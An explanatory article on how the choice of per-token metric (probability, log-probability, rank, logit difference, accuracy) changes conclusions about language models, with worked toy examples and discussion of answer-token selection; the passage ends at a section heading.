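# How the choice of per-token metric changes conclusions about language models

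## From a model's output to a score

A large language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given a starting text, called the prompt, the model computes a score for every token that could come next. Its vocabulary typically contains between 50,000 and 200,000 tokens. A chatbot writes its answer by picking one token, adding it to the text and running the model again. To test whether a model has a particular piece of knowledge or skill, researchers often don't generate an answer. They choose a prompt with one right continuation, run the model once and look at that continuation's score.

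A typical test prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", where the right next token is "Paris". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a prompt of the same form ("The Space Needle is located in the city of", answer "Seattle") to find out where a model stores facts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, ran a prompt almost identical to the Eiffel Tower one through GPT-2 medium, a small and old model, to compare metrics. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) includes a close variant of the Eiffel Tower prompt in its tests of a Ministral model.

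### Logits and probabilities

A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate token, and it can be any real number. Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens and produces the logits in the table below after the Eiffel Tower prompt. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

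p(Paris) = e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^2.5 + e^2.0 + e^1.0 + e^0.5) = 54.60 / 78.54 = 0.695

| Token | Logit | e^logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.695 |
| London | 2.5 | 12.18 | 0.155 |
| Rome | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.094 |
| France | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.035 |
| the | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.021 |
| Sum | | 78.54 | 1.000 |

The exponential makes every share positive, and the division makes the shares sum to 1. A real model does the same calculation with a much longer table. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a four-word example in which logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08.

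Logits have no fixed zero. Adding 1 to all five logits in the table multiplies every exponential and their sum by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. A logit of 4.0 therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the others. Heimersheim and Nanda call the bare logit a somewhat unprincipled metric for this reason, although they find that it tends to work in practice.

Temperature also affects the probabilities. Programs that generate text often divide all the logits by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the top word's probability from .44 to .59 without changing the order of the words. Probabilities are comparable only at the same temperature, and measurements usually use 1, which leaves the logits unchanged.

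### Five metrics on one prompt

**Probability** is the share the softmax assigns to the right token, here 0.695. Meng and colleagues used it to search for stored facts. They corrupted the model's representation of the landmark's name, restored one internal state at a time, and recorded how much of the right answer's probability returned.

**Log-probability** is the natural logarithm of that share, ln 0.695 = −0.364. It is 0 when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Halving the probability always lowers the log-probability by 0.693, whether from 0.8 to 0.4 or from 0.002 to 0.001. When developers train a model to predict text, the loss they minimise is the negative log-probability of the token that came next.

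**Rank** is the token's position in the vocabulary sorted by logit. "Paris" has rank 1. Some researchers, including Heimersheim and Nanda, count from 0, so their rank 0 is rank 1 here.

**Logit difference** is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a foil, a specific wrong answer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) pairs the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, which makes "Rome" the natural foil. The logit difference is then 4.0 − 2.0 = 2.0. With "London" as the foil it would be 1.5, so the number can't be interpreted without knowing the foil.

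This metric has a convenient equivalent. The log-probability of any token is its logit minus the logarithm of the softmax sum, and that sum is the same for every token in the table. Subtract one log-probability from another and it cancels, a derivation that *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) writes out in full:

ln p(Paris) − ln p(Rome) = (4.0 − ln 78.54) − (2.0 − ln 78.54) = 2.0

So the logit difference is also the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A difference of 2.0 means that "Paris" is e^2.0, or 7.39, times as probable as "Rome", which matches the ratio of their probabilities, 0.695 / 0.094. The logits of the other three tokens, such as "London", don't affect this ratio, however large they are.

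**Accuracy** is the share of prompts on which the right answer ranks first. On a single prompt it can only be 1 or 0, and here it is 1. Papers differ in what they rank the answer against. Meng and colleagues count an answer as correct when it has the highest probability of any token in the vocabulary. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) gives each model two or three candidate answers and counts the question as correct when the right candidate has the highest log-probability (summed over its tokens, if it has several). The two versions can give very different scores. Suppose that after "The Colosseum is in the city of" the toy model gives "the" a logit of 3.0, "Rome" 2.6 and everything else less. Its accuracy over the two landmarks is then 50% if the right answer must rank first in the whole vocabulary, and 100% if it only has to rank first among the three listed cities.

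| Metric | Calculation for "Paris" | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 54.60 / 78.54 | 0.695 |
| Log-probability | ln 0.695 | −0.364 |
| Rank | place in the vocabulary by logit | 1 |
| Logit difference, foil "Rome" | 4.0 − 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Accuracy, whole vocabulary | "Paris" comes first | 1 |

Two other metrics use the probabilities of more than two tokens. KL divergence measures how far the model's whole output distribution is from a second one, such as the same model's output after a researcher has disabled part of it. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each choice's probability and its correct value (1 for "Paris", 0 for the rest). Lower is better, and the score here is 0.127 if all five tokens count as choices.

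### Why researchers measure a single token

All of this assumes a narrow behaviour, meaning a set of prompts that each have one checkable continuation. Completing sentences of the form "X is in the city of" with the right city is a narrow behaviour, while "knows geography" is too broad.

Much of the work on narrow behaviours comes from interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside a model. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe the first step of such a study as choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicits it and a metric. They prefer a clearly defined behaviour because a vague one would bring several mechanisms into view at once. The examples they collect from earlier work show how the metric has varied with the task:

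- For a sentence that first sends John and Mary to a store and then breaks off after "Mary gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is "John" and the metric is the logit difference between the two names. This task is indirect object identification.
- For "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", any two-digit ending above 17 is right, and the metric is the probability of all the right endings minus that of the wrong ones. (Here the single continuation has become a set of them, but a program can still check it.)
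- For "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", the answer is "ley" and the metric is the negative log-probability.

Measuring one token takes much less work than letting the model write freely and having a person or another model grade the text. It requires one run of the model per prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing many metrics because each takes little computation compared with that run. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) chose indirect object identification partly because a one-token answer is easy to score. They ran 300 prompts through GPT-2 small on a laptop in about ten minutes, including the time to record the model's internal activations.

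Computing the score from the logits is also exact, because it involves no grader's judgement and the same logits always give the same score. The logits themselves are slightly less dependable, because chips from different vendors round numbers differently. *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (2026) notes that a change of the smallest size the number format allows can reorder low-ranked tokens or even put a different token on top. Tokens change order only when they are nearly tied, so this should matter mostly for rank and accuracy in those cases.

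The last advantage is sensitivity. Raising the logit of "Paris" in the toy model from 4.0 to 4.1 increases its probability from 0.695 to 0.716, its log-probability from −0.364 to −0.334 and its logit difference from 2.0 to 2.1. A model that always writes its top token would answer "Paris" in both cases, so a grader would see no change. Rank and accuracy would not change either, because they are threshold metrics, which change only when one token overtakes another. Probability, log-probability and logit difference are continuous metrics, which respond to small changes in the logits. *Look Before You Leap* (2023), a study of how models retrieve information from a prompt, uses accuracy as its main metric because it is easy to interpret, and adds token probability because accuracy does not show how far ahead the top token is.

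When researchers score only the first token, they have no guarantee that it predicts the written answer. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites earlier work in which the two disagreed on more than 60% of items in one dataset of subjective questions. *Anosognosia in LLMs* avoids first-token probabilities for this reason and scores whole candidate answers instead, but that may not be enough either. On *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a benchmark of healthcare exam questions, models did notably worse when researchers scored each option by log-probability than when they prompted the models to answer, perhaps because a model that scores options one by one cannot compare them. The mismatch between score and written answer is probably least serious for prompts like the Eiffel Tower one, where the next token is the whole answer. On a multiple-choice exam, a one-token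 score is evidence about the next-token distribution, and researchers need a separate check to support a claim about what the model would write.

### One set of logits, several conclusions

Different metrics can give different impressions of the same outputs. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 sentences of the John-and-Mary kind. The right name scored above the other name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56, and its mean probability was 49%. A logit difference of 3.56 corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, so the model was not guessing between the two names, and most of the remaining probability presumably lay on other words. Someone who saw only the mean probability might conclude that it was guessing, while someone who saw only the 99.3% would think the task solved.

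Moghadasi and Ghaderi report a fourth number for the same model and task. They had GPT-2 small generate its most probable tokens and checked whether the first word was the right name, which gave an accuracy of 79.7%. We can't attribute the whole gap between 99.3% and 79.7% to the metric, because the prompts also differ. In their set, the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts in which somebody hands over "the keys", but on only 19 of the other 255. The metrics do differ, though, since their test compared the right name with every token in the vocabulary, while the 99.3% came from comparing it with only one other.

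All five metrics are computed from the same logits, yet they can support different conclusions about a model. The choice of metric can therefore affect three kinds of published finding. Some researchers claim that an ability appears suddenly rather than gradually as models grow. Others claim to have found a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections that carries out a narrow behaviour. Many compare two models, or two versions of one model, and conclude that one is better at a particular behaviour.

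## How the five metrics can disagree

When the logit of "Paris" rises and every other logit stays the same, the three continuous metrics rise by different amounts. For probability and log-probability, the amount depends on the initial probability of "Paris".

### How each metric responds to one logit

Call the right token's logit z and its probability p. If S is the sum of e^logit over all the other tokens, then

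p = e^z / (e^z + S)

and the quotient rule gives the rate at which p changes with z:

dp/dz = e^z × S / (e^z + S)² = p(1 − p)

The last step works because e^z / (e^z + S) is p and S / (e^z + S) is 1 − p. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026), a paper on training language models, contains the same derivation for every pair of tokens in a vocabulary.

The rate for log-probability is 1 − p, which is the rate for probability divided by p. The logit difference is z minus a fixed number, so its rate is 1. Rank and accuracy have a rate of 0 almost everywhere and jump where z passes another token's logit.

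These rates hold for small changes. For larger changes, the odds, p / (1 − p), are easier to use. They equal e^z / S, so adding 2 to z multiplies them by e^2, or 7.39, whatever their starting value. The table shows the effect on an unlikely token, a plausible one and a nearly certain one.

| Probability before | Probability after | Change in probability | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
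|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | +0.06 | +1.94 | +2 |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | +0.46 | +0.93 | +2 |
| 0.990 | 0.999 | +0.009 | +0.009 | +2 |

Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

The table has no column for rank because these numbers don't determine it. A probability above 0.5 guarantees rank 1, but below that the rank depends on how the other tokens divide the remaining probability. In the middle row, the right token must rank first afterwards, since no other token can have more than 0.24, but it may not have ranked first before. In the first row, it could have any rank near the top both before and after.

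The difference between p(1 − p) and 1 − p also matters in training. Log-probability, the usual training objective, changes fastest for tokens the model gives low probability. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, trained models to maximise plain probability instead, which gives such tokens almost no weight. This worked much better on mathematics, where the models were already strong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, averaged 36.5% on five benchmarks, against 22.7% with the usual method. The two methods did about equally well on medical questions, and log-probability did better on a kind of text puzzle that was almost new to the models.

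### Saturation

In the last row of the table, the logit rises as much as in the other rows, but probability and log-probability barely change. This is called saturation, which means a metric is so close to its limit that it hardly changes when the logits do. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026), a paper on classifiers, derives saturation from the same p(1 − p) formula. Once the probability passes about 0.99, one input can be ten times as far as another from the point where the classifier would change its answer and still get practically the same score.

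Probability saturates at both ends, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when p is close to 0 or 1. Log-probability saturates only when p is close to 1. For tokens with p close to 0, its rate is almost exactly 1, the same as for logit difference, so the two metrics record almost the same gain for such tokens.

Saturation near 0 can hide the effect of pushing a token down. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, notes that logits can reveal a part of the model that demotes a particular answer. After the softmax, a demoted answer and an ordinary irrelevant word both have a probability of about 0, so the demotion is invisible. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a related problem with metrics that compare the scores of a large set of words for living things with those of a set for lifeless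 things. A version based on probabilities gave numerically compressed values, so the study used an average logit difference instead. Presumably most words in such a set get a probability near 0 in any given sentence, so their average can hardly move.

A small change in probability can still matter when the probability is already close to 1. Going from 0.990 to 0.9986 cuts the chance of drawing a wrong token from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 700. Someone who generates millions of answers would care about that, although a plot of probability would look flat.

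### Size, shape and order

Changing the metric can have three effects on a result, and they differ in how much damage they do.

The choice of metric can change the **size** of an effect. Suppose two interventions each add 2 to the logit, one on a prompt where the model starts at a probability of 0.30 and the other on a prompt where it starts at 0.990. The effects are equal in logit difference, but the first is more than 50 times as large in probability. A large effect can also disappear under a threshold metric such as accuracy. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) disabled five components of a small model called OLMoE on the John-and-Mary task, and the mean logit difference between the names fell from 3.95 to 0.95 while accuracy changed by less than a percentage point. Conversely, a small change is enough to flip the answer when the model is close to the boundary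 between two answers, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*. In patching experiments, which are used to find the parts of a model behind a behaviour, Zhang and Nanda measured the weight of one token position as a ratio and got 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference.

The choice of metric can also change the shape of a curve. Suppose a model's vocabulary has only two tokens, the right answer and the foil, and their logit difference increases by 2 at every step of a process such as training.

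| Logit difference | Log-probability | Probability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −5.01 | 0.007 | 0 |
| −3 | −3.05 | 0.047 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.31 | 0.269 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 3 | −0.05 | 0.953 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.01 | 0.993 | 1 |

The first column rises linearly. Log-probability rises almost as fast at first and then flattens out. Probability follows an S-curve, with nearly half of its rise in the step from −1 to 1. All of accuracy's rise happens in that step. Averaged over many prompts, accuracy would rise more smoothly, because different prompts cross the threshold at different steps.

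Heimersheim and Nanda's experiment with the Eiffel Tower prompt in GPT-2 medium gives a real example. They copied activations from one run into another, one layer at a time, and plotted several metrics by layer. The right answer's rank jumped around layer 15, where the answer passed the last two tokens ranked above it. Around layer 17, a modest increase in logit difference produced a jump in probability. Log-probability levelled off after layer 17 and probability after layer 18. A reader would conclude that the answer emerges at layer 15 from the rank curve, but at layer 17 from the probability curve.

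The last and most serious effect is a reversal of **order**, in which two metrics computed from the same outputs rank two models (or components, or circuits) in opposite ways. Someone who knows the formulas can convert a size or reinterpret a curve, but a reversal changes the conclusion about which one is better.

If only the right token's logit changes, no metric gets worse when another gets better, although some may stay the same. Metrics can move in opposite directions only if the other tokens' logits change or the metrics are averaged over several prompts.

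### Reversals on a single prompt

On a single prompt, probability and log-probability always order models the same way, because the logarithm is an increasing function. If model A gives "Paris" a higher probability than model B does, it also gives it a higher log-probability. Rank and whole-vocabulary accuracy can't order two models in opposite ways on one prompt either, because accuracy is 1 when the correct token's rank is 1 and 0 otherwise. But if neither model ranks the correct token first, both have an accuracy of 0 even when their ranks differ.

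Other pairs of metrics can disagree because they depend on different tokens. In the toy model from the Eiffel Tower example, raising the logit of "London" from 2.5 to 3.5 lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.695 to 0.549 and its log-probability from −0.364 to −0.600, but the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" stays at 2.0. In general, raising a third token's logit lowers the right answer's log-probability at a rate equal to the third token's probability.

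That is enough to construct a reversal. Two models read "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of":

- Model A gives "Paris" 0.30, "Rome" 0.03 and "the" 0.35.
- Model B gives "Paris" 0.40 and "Rome" 0.20.

In both models every token not listed gets less than "Paris".

| Metric | Model A | Model B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.30 | 0.40 | B |
| Log-probability | −1.20 | −0.92 | B |
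| Rank | 2 | 1 | B |
| Accuracy, whole vocabulary | 0 | 1 | B |
| Logit difference, foil "Rome" | 2.30 | 0.69 | A |

Model A considers "Paris" ten times as probable as "Rome", and model B only twice. If the question is how firmly the model tells the two cities apart, A is better. If the question is whether it will write "Paris" next, B is better. Neither metric is wrong here. (Accuracy over the two listed cities would be 1 for both models and would settle nothing.)

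This example needs a third token because, with a two-token vocabulary, the logit difference d determines every metric. The probability, for instance, is p = 1 / (1 + e^−d). No metric can then reverse another's conclusion on a single prompt.

Rank and probability can also disagree. Suppose one model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 and "the" 0.45, while another gives "Paris" 0.10 and spreads the rest thinly over thousands of other words. The first model gives "Paris" a higher probability but a worse rank.

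Xu's measurements include what looks like a real case of the first kind. Xu gave 500 John-and-Mary sentences to three models with about a billion active parameters each, and two of them, OLMo and OLMoE, came out as follows:

| Metric, averaged over 500 prompts | OLMo | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, whole vocabulary | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Right name scores above the other name | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Logit difference between the names | 3.64 | 3.95 |

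OLMo is far ahead in accuracy, but OLMoE is slightly ahead in logit difference. Xu attributes this disagreement to function words and punctuation, which in OLMoE outranked both names on about 41% of the prompts, as "the" does in model A. The gap in accuracy is too large to be chance. The gap in logit difference is only 0.31 and has no error estimate, so it is safer to say that the two models choose between the names about equally well than to say that OLMoE does it better.

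There is also a reason to be careful with this data. Xu reports that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of the prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% for the same model on very similar sentences. Differences in prompts seem unlikely to explain the whole gap. The experiment should be repeated, though the contrast between OLMo and OLMoE may well appear again.

### Reversals from averaging

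Nobody draws conclusions about a model from one prompt, and averaging creates new ways to disagree, even for probability and log-probability. Suppose the models now see two prompts:

| | Right token, prompt 1 | Right token, prompt 2 | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.455 | −2.36 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 | −0.92 |

By both metrics, A is better on the first prompt and B is better on the second. A's advantage is larger in probability (0.50 versus 0.39), but B's is larger in log-probability (3.69 versus 0.81).

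Accuracy could favor either model. Model A almost certainly gets the first prompt right and the second wrong, so it scores 50%. Model B's score depends on the probabilities of the other tokens. It scores 100% if no other token reaches 0.40 on either prompt, but 0% if some other token has 0.45 on both.

In *Reduced perplexity*, Nelson (2016) distinguishes mean log-probability, which is the logarithm of the geometric mean of the probabilities (the nth root of their product), from mean probability, which is their arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is 0.095 for A and 0.40 for B. Rare, confident misses lower the geometric mean sharply. Nelson calls the arithmetic mean a measure of decisiveness, since it favors forecasts that put high probability on one outcome.

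Nelson's example used a statistical classifier with up to ten input features, fitted to only 25 samples. As the number of features grew, the arithmetic mean kept rising. The geometric mean peaked at 0.63 with six features and then fell, while classification accuracy levelled off at 84%. A researcher would therefore choose a different number of features depending on which mean they used. In another of Nelson's tests, the classifier gave a probability of zero to some events that then happened, so its geometric mean was zero, although with four features it classified 75% of cases correctly.

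A language model's softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, except through rounding, but the probability can be so small that one prompt accounts for most of the mean log-probability. If the right token has probability 0.9 on 99 prompts and 0.0000000001 on one, the mean log-probability is −0.335, and the one prompt contributes more than two thirds of it. Its low probability might reflect a serious failure of the model or a typing error in the test set.

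#### Which mean is better?

Mean probability is the expected share of prompts on which a program will draw the right next token if it samples at random in proportion to the model's probabilities. Li and colleagues describe maximising it as maximising expected accuracy.

The argument against mean probability is that it isn't a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief, and *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021), a paper on such rules, uses the plain probability of the outcome as its example of one that isn't. Suppose a model has evidence that makes "Paris" 60% likely and "Rome" 40% likely to be right. If it reports 0.6 and 0.4, its expected probability score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it puts everything on "Paris", its expected score is 0.60. Mean probability therefore rewards overstating confidence. Mean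 log-probability doesn't, because giving "Rome" zero probability would bring an infinite penalty 40% of the time. This matters for a study of whether models represent their own uncertainty accurately, and much less for a set of easy prompts on which a good model should be nearly certain.

#### Confidence against accuracy

Mean log-probability has a weakness of its own: it can favour the less accurate of two models. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, analysed this for perplexity, which is e raised to the negative of the mean log-probability, so that lower is better. They consider a model that chooses between two answers and always gives its choice the same probability c. If it is right on a share a of the prompts, then

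mean log-probability = a ln c + (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.80 has a mean log-probability of −0.50. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always gives its choice 0.99 has a worse mean, −0.70, because the correct token's log-probability is −4.6 whenever the model is wrong. At that confidence, it would need to be right about 89% of the time to match the first model's score.

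The formula assumes identical confidence on every prompt, which no real model has, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They trained a small model to tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s, using strings of up to 16 digits, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, perplexity and accuracy agreed well across the saved copies, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with better perplexity tended to have worse accuracy. The most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. The experiment covers only one small model on one artificial task, chosen because models have difficulty extending it to longer strings, but it suggests that perplexity and accuracy are more likely to disagree on prompts unlike the training data, where a model may be confident and wrong.

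Researchers noticed the same disagreement in image classifiers years earlier. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reports that networks can overfit in log-probability without overfitting in accuracy. Late in training, accuracy improved while log-probability got worse.

Metrics can disagree even when they are all proper scores. Log-probability and the Brier score are both proper, but Du (2020) notes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that such scores need not rank forecasters in the same order unless one forecaster is perfect. Machete (2011) proves this for these two scores in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*. Suppose it rains on 80% of days, one forecaster always says 95% and another always says 64%. The expected Brier score for a two-way forecast depends only on the size of the error, which is 15 points for the first forecaster and 16 for the second, so the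 first does better. But the second has the better expected log-probability, at −0.56 compared with −0.64. When errors are about the same size, log-probability is better for the more cautious forecaster.

#### Averages of the other metrics

Logit difference doesn't saturate, so a few easy prompts can raise the average enough to hide failures on others. A model with logit differences of 10 and −1 on two prompts has a mean of 4.5, while a model with 2 and 2 has a mean of 2. But the second model gives the right answer a higher logit than the foil on both prompts, and the first does so on only one.

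A few bad predictions can dominate the mean rank, because the correct token's rank can run into the tens of thousands. Suppose one model ranks the correct tokens for two prompts 1st and 1,000th, and another ranks both 2nd. The first model has a much worse mean rank (500.5 against 2) but higher accuracy (50% against 0%). The median rank is less sensitive to extremes, but it wouldn't help here because the median of two numbers is the same as their mean.

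### The case for each metric

Heimersheim and Nanda compare metrics on four properties: whether the metric is continuous, whether it is linear in the model's confidence, whether it measures the choice between two names separately from the probability that any name comes next, and whether it can give a false positive when an intervention merely breaks the model. Logit difference has all four, the last of which is a drawback. Log-probability is continuous, and linear except near a probability of 1. Probability is only continuous. Threshold metrics have none of the four properties, so they avoid the false positive.

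These two researchers trust **logit difference** most when metrics disagree. Their main reason is that the parts of a transformer (the usual design of a language model) add their outputs together, and the logits are nearly a linear function of the sum. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference on every prompt, but its effect on the probability depends on the rest of the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) also favors logit difference over counting flipped answers in patching experiments. These arguments concern explaining a model's internals, so they matter less to someone who only wants to know what the model will write.

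The logit difference can give a false positive. Suppose the right answer to a prompt is "Paris", but a model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.70 and "Paris" 0.05, a logit difference of −2.64. A researcher then damages the model so badly that all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary become equally likely. The logit difference rises to 0, which looks like a large improvement, but the probability of "Paris" has dropped from 0.05 to 0.00002. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately, since the difference can rise because the right answer's logit rose or because the wrong answer's fell.

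Log-probability would show the damage in this example, falling from −3.0 to −10.8. It would not show the damage if the model had started out giving "Paris" one chance in a million, because making all tokens equally likely would then have raised the log-probability of "Paris" too.

**Log-probability** accounts for every competing token without requiring the researcher to name one, and it still registers changes when the right answer is very unlikely. However, it saturates when the probability is near 1, and it doesn't distinguish between different causes of an increase. A component that raises the logits of both "John" and "Mary" increases the log-probability of "John", even if it contributes nothing to the choice between them. Lowering the logits of the leading competitors also increases it.

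**Probability** shares those drawbacks and also saturates near 0. But it is easy to interpret and runs from 0 to 1 for every model. Wiegreffe and colleagues give this as one reason to report probabilities alongside logits, since the scale of the logits often differs between models.

**Rank** depends only on the order of the tokens. Halving all the logits in the toy Eiffel Tower example lowers the probability of "Paris" from 0.695 to 0.447 and its logit difference from 2.0 to 1.0, but its rank stays at 1. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025), which tests models on specialist vocabulary, uses rank as its main metric because the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated and rank separates what a model knows from how confident it is. Rank also works better for prompts with several good continuations. If three correct terms share most of the probability, each has a modest probability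 but none ranks below third. However, rank doesn't show how large the gaps between tokens are, so a second-ranked token may be almost as probable as the first or a thousand times less probable.

**Accuracy** discards the most information of the five metrics, but it is often what users care about. Someone who asks where the Eiffel Tower is wants the right city, and if the program always writes the top token, it makes no difference whether the model gave that city a probability of 0.6 or 0.9. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge this and consider threshold metrics a good fit for confirming a finished explanation, but advise against them for exploration. When many components each contribute a little, accuracy may change only with the component that pushes the answer over the threshold, so the others seem to contribute nothing.

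They also regard agreement among several metrics as stronger evidence than the result of any one metric. That is reasonable, but agreement isn't proof, since Geng and colleagues found that KL divergence, logit difference and probability difference could each favour the worse of two circuits.

| Metric | Depends on | Unaffected by | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | The right token's share of the whole vocabulary | How the other tokens divide the rest | The model is near 0 or 1, or bluffs |
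| Log-probability | The same share, on a logarithmic scale | How the other tokens divide the rest | The model is near 1, or a few very low values dominate the mean |
| Logit difference | The logits of the right token and the foil | Every other token | A third token comes first, or damage has flattened the output |
| Rank | How many tokens score higher | The size of the gaps, and overall confidence | Near-ties change places, or a few very bad ranks dominate the mean |
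| Accuracy | Whether the right token comes first | Any change that leaves the top token in place | Large effects stop short of the threshold, or small ones cross it |

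## Choosing the answer tokens and the alternatives

Before computing any of the five metrics, a researcher has to decide which strings count as the right answer and what to compare them with. The researcher has more to decide when an answer has several tokens or the model reasons before answering. Any of these decisions can change a score as much as the choice of metric does.

### Which strings count as the answer

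Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, use different tokens for a word with a space before it and the same word without one. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model normally continues with " Paris", including the space. A researcher who looks up "Paris" without the space will probably find a tiny probability and may wrongly conclude that the model hasn't learned where the tower is. The researcher can catch this mistake by printing the model's ten most probable tokens, since " Paris" will be near the top.

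On multiple-choice tests the effect is smaller and harder to notice. The prompt usually lists the choices under letters and ends with "Answer:", and the researcher compares the scores of the letters. Some researchers put a space at the end of the prompt and score "D", while others leave it out and score " D". These are different tokens, numbered 35 and 423 in Llama 3.1's vocabulary. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two conventions for 15 models on MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Every model was more accurate when the space was part of the letter's token, by up to 2.5 percentage points. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a short text, the same change raised Qwen 2.5 72B's accuracy by more than 11 points.

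The top model on MMLU changed too. With the separate space, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct led Qwen 2.5 72B, 82.3% to 81.9%. With the joined space, Qwen led, 83.2% to 82.6%. Both leads are under a point, so it is safer to treat the two models as about equally good at this test.

Capital letters cause the same problem, and synonyms cause a worse one. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a multiple-choice question about a person who wants to submerge himself in water. The options are "Whirlpool bath", "Puddle" and two kinds of cup. A model may put much of its probability on "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, and leave less for "Whirlpool bath" than for "Puddle". When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gave "U.S. of A." a lower probability than "Canada".

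If a researcher can list the variants, the remedy is to add up their probabilities. Suppose a model gives "USA" 0.30, "America" 0.25 and "Canada" 0.35. The right answer then has a probability of 0.55 and ranks first, although neither of its two forms does. Its log-probability is ln 0.55 = −0.60. (Adding the two log-probabilities would be wrong, because that multiplies the probabilities.)

Often nobody can list all the variants. Holtzman and colleagues therefore compare each choice with its own baseline:

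score = ln P(choice | question) − ln P(choice | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short text such as "? the answer is:". Suppose the question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" from one in ten million to one in ten thousand, and the probability of "Puddle" from one in ten thousand to one in a thousand. "Puddle" is still ten times as probable, but "Whirlpool bath" scores higher, 6.9 to 2.3. This score is a version of pointwise mutual information (PMI).

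With the largest GPT-3 model, PMI scoring raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA, the source of the bath question. It lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions.

Competition between synonyms is a less certain explanation for the gains. Holtzman and colleagues tested it on COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, by reversing the items. They asked which reason makes "the bar closed" more probable, instead of which reason is more probable after "The bar closed because". Both choices are then scored on the same string, so neither loses probability to its own synonyms. In one example, changing the reason from 3 AM to 3:30 AM lowered its log-probability from about −16 to −20, making it about 55 times less probable, but made almost no difference in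 the reversed version.

On the reversed items, plain probability and PMI had identical accuracy, and the researchers concluded that competition was the main cause of the difference between them. But the two rules have to agree on these items, because the baseline is the same for both choices. A better test compares plain probability's accuracy on the reversed items with its accuracy on the originals. It was higher on the reversed items for four of the eight model sizes, lower for three and equal for one. The reversed sentences may be less natural, which could hide part of the benefit, but these results are weak evidence that competition was the main cause.

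Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when counting the probability of synonyms can't change the model's choice. Any probability not on the listed choices lies on other strings, and in the worst case these are all synonyms of the runner-up. The top choice therefore stays on top if this remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two. If "Whirlpool bath" has 0.55, "Puddle" has 0.35 and the remainder is 0.10, the gap is 0.20, so "Whirlpool bath" would still win.

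For instruction-tuned models, this condition held on at least 95% of questions when the prompt listed the choices and included two worked examples. PMI scoring generally lowered accuracy for the strongest models in the study. It helped when the prompt didn't list the choices, so it seems best to use it only in that case.

### What to compare the answer with

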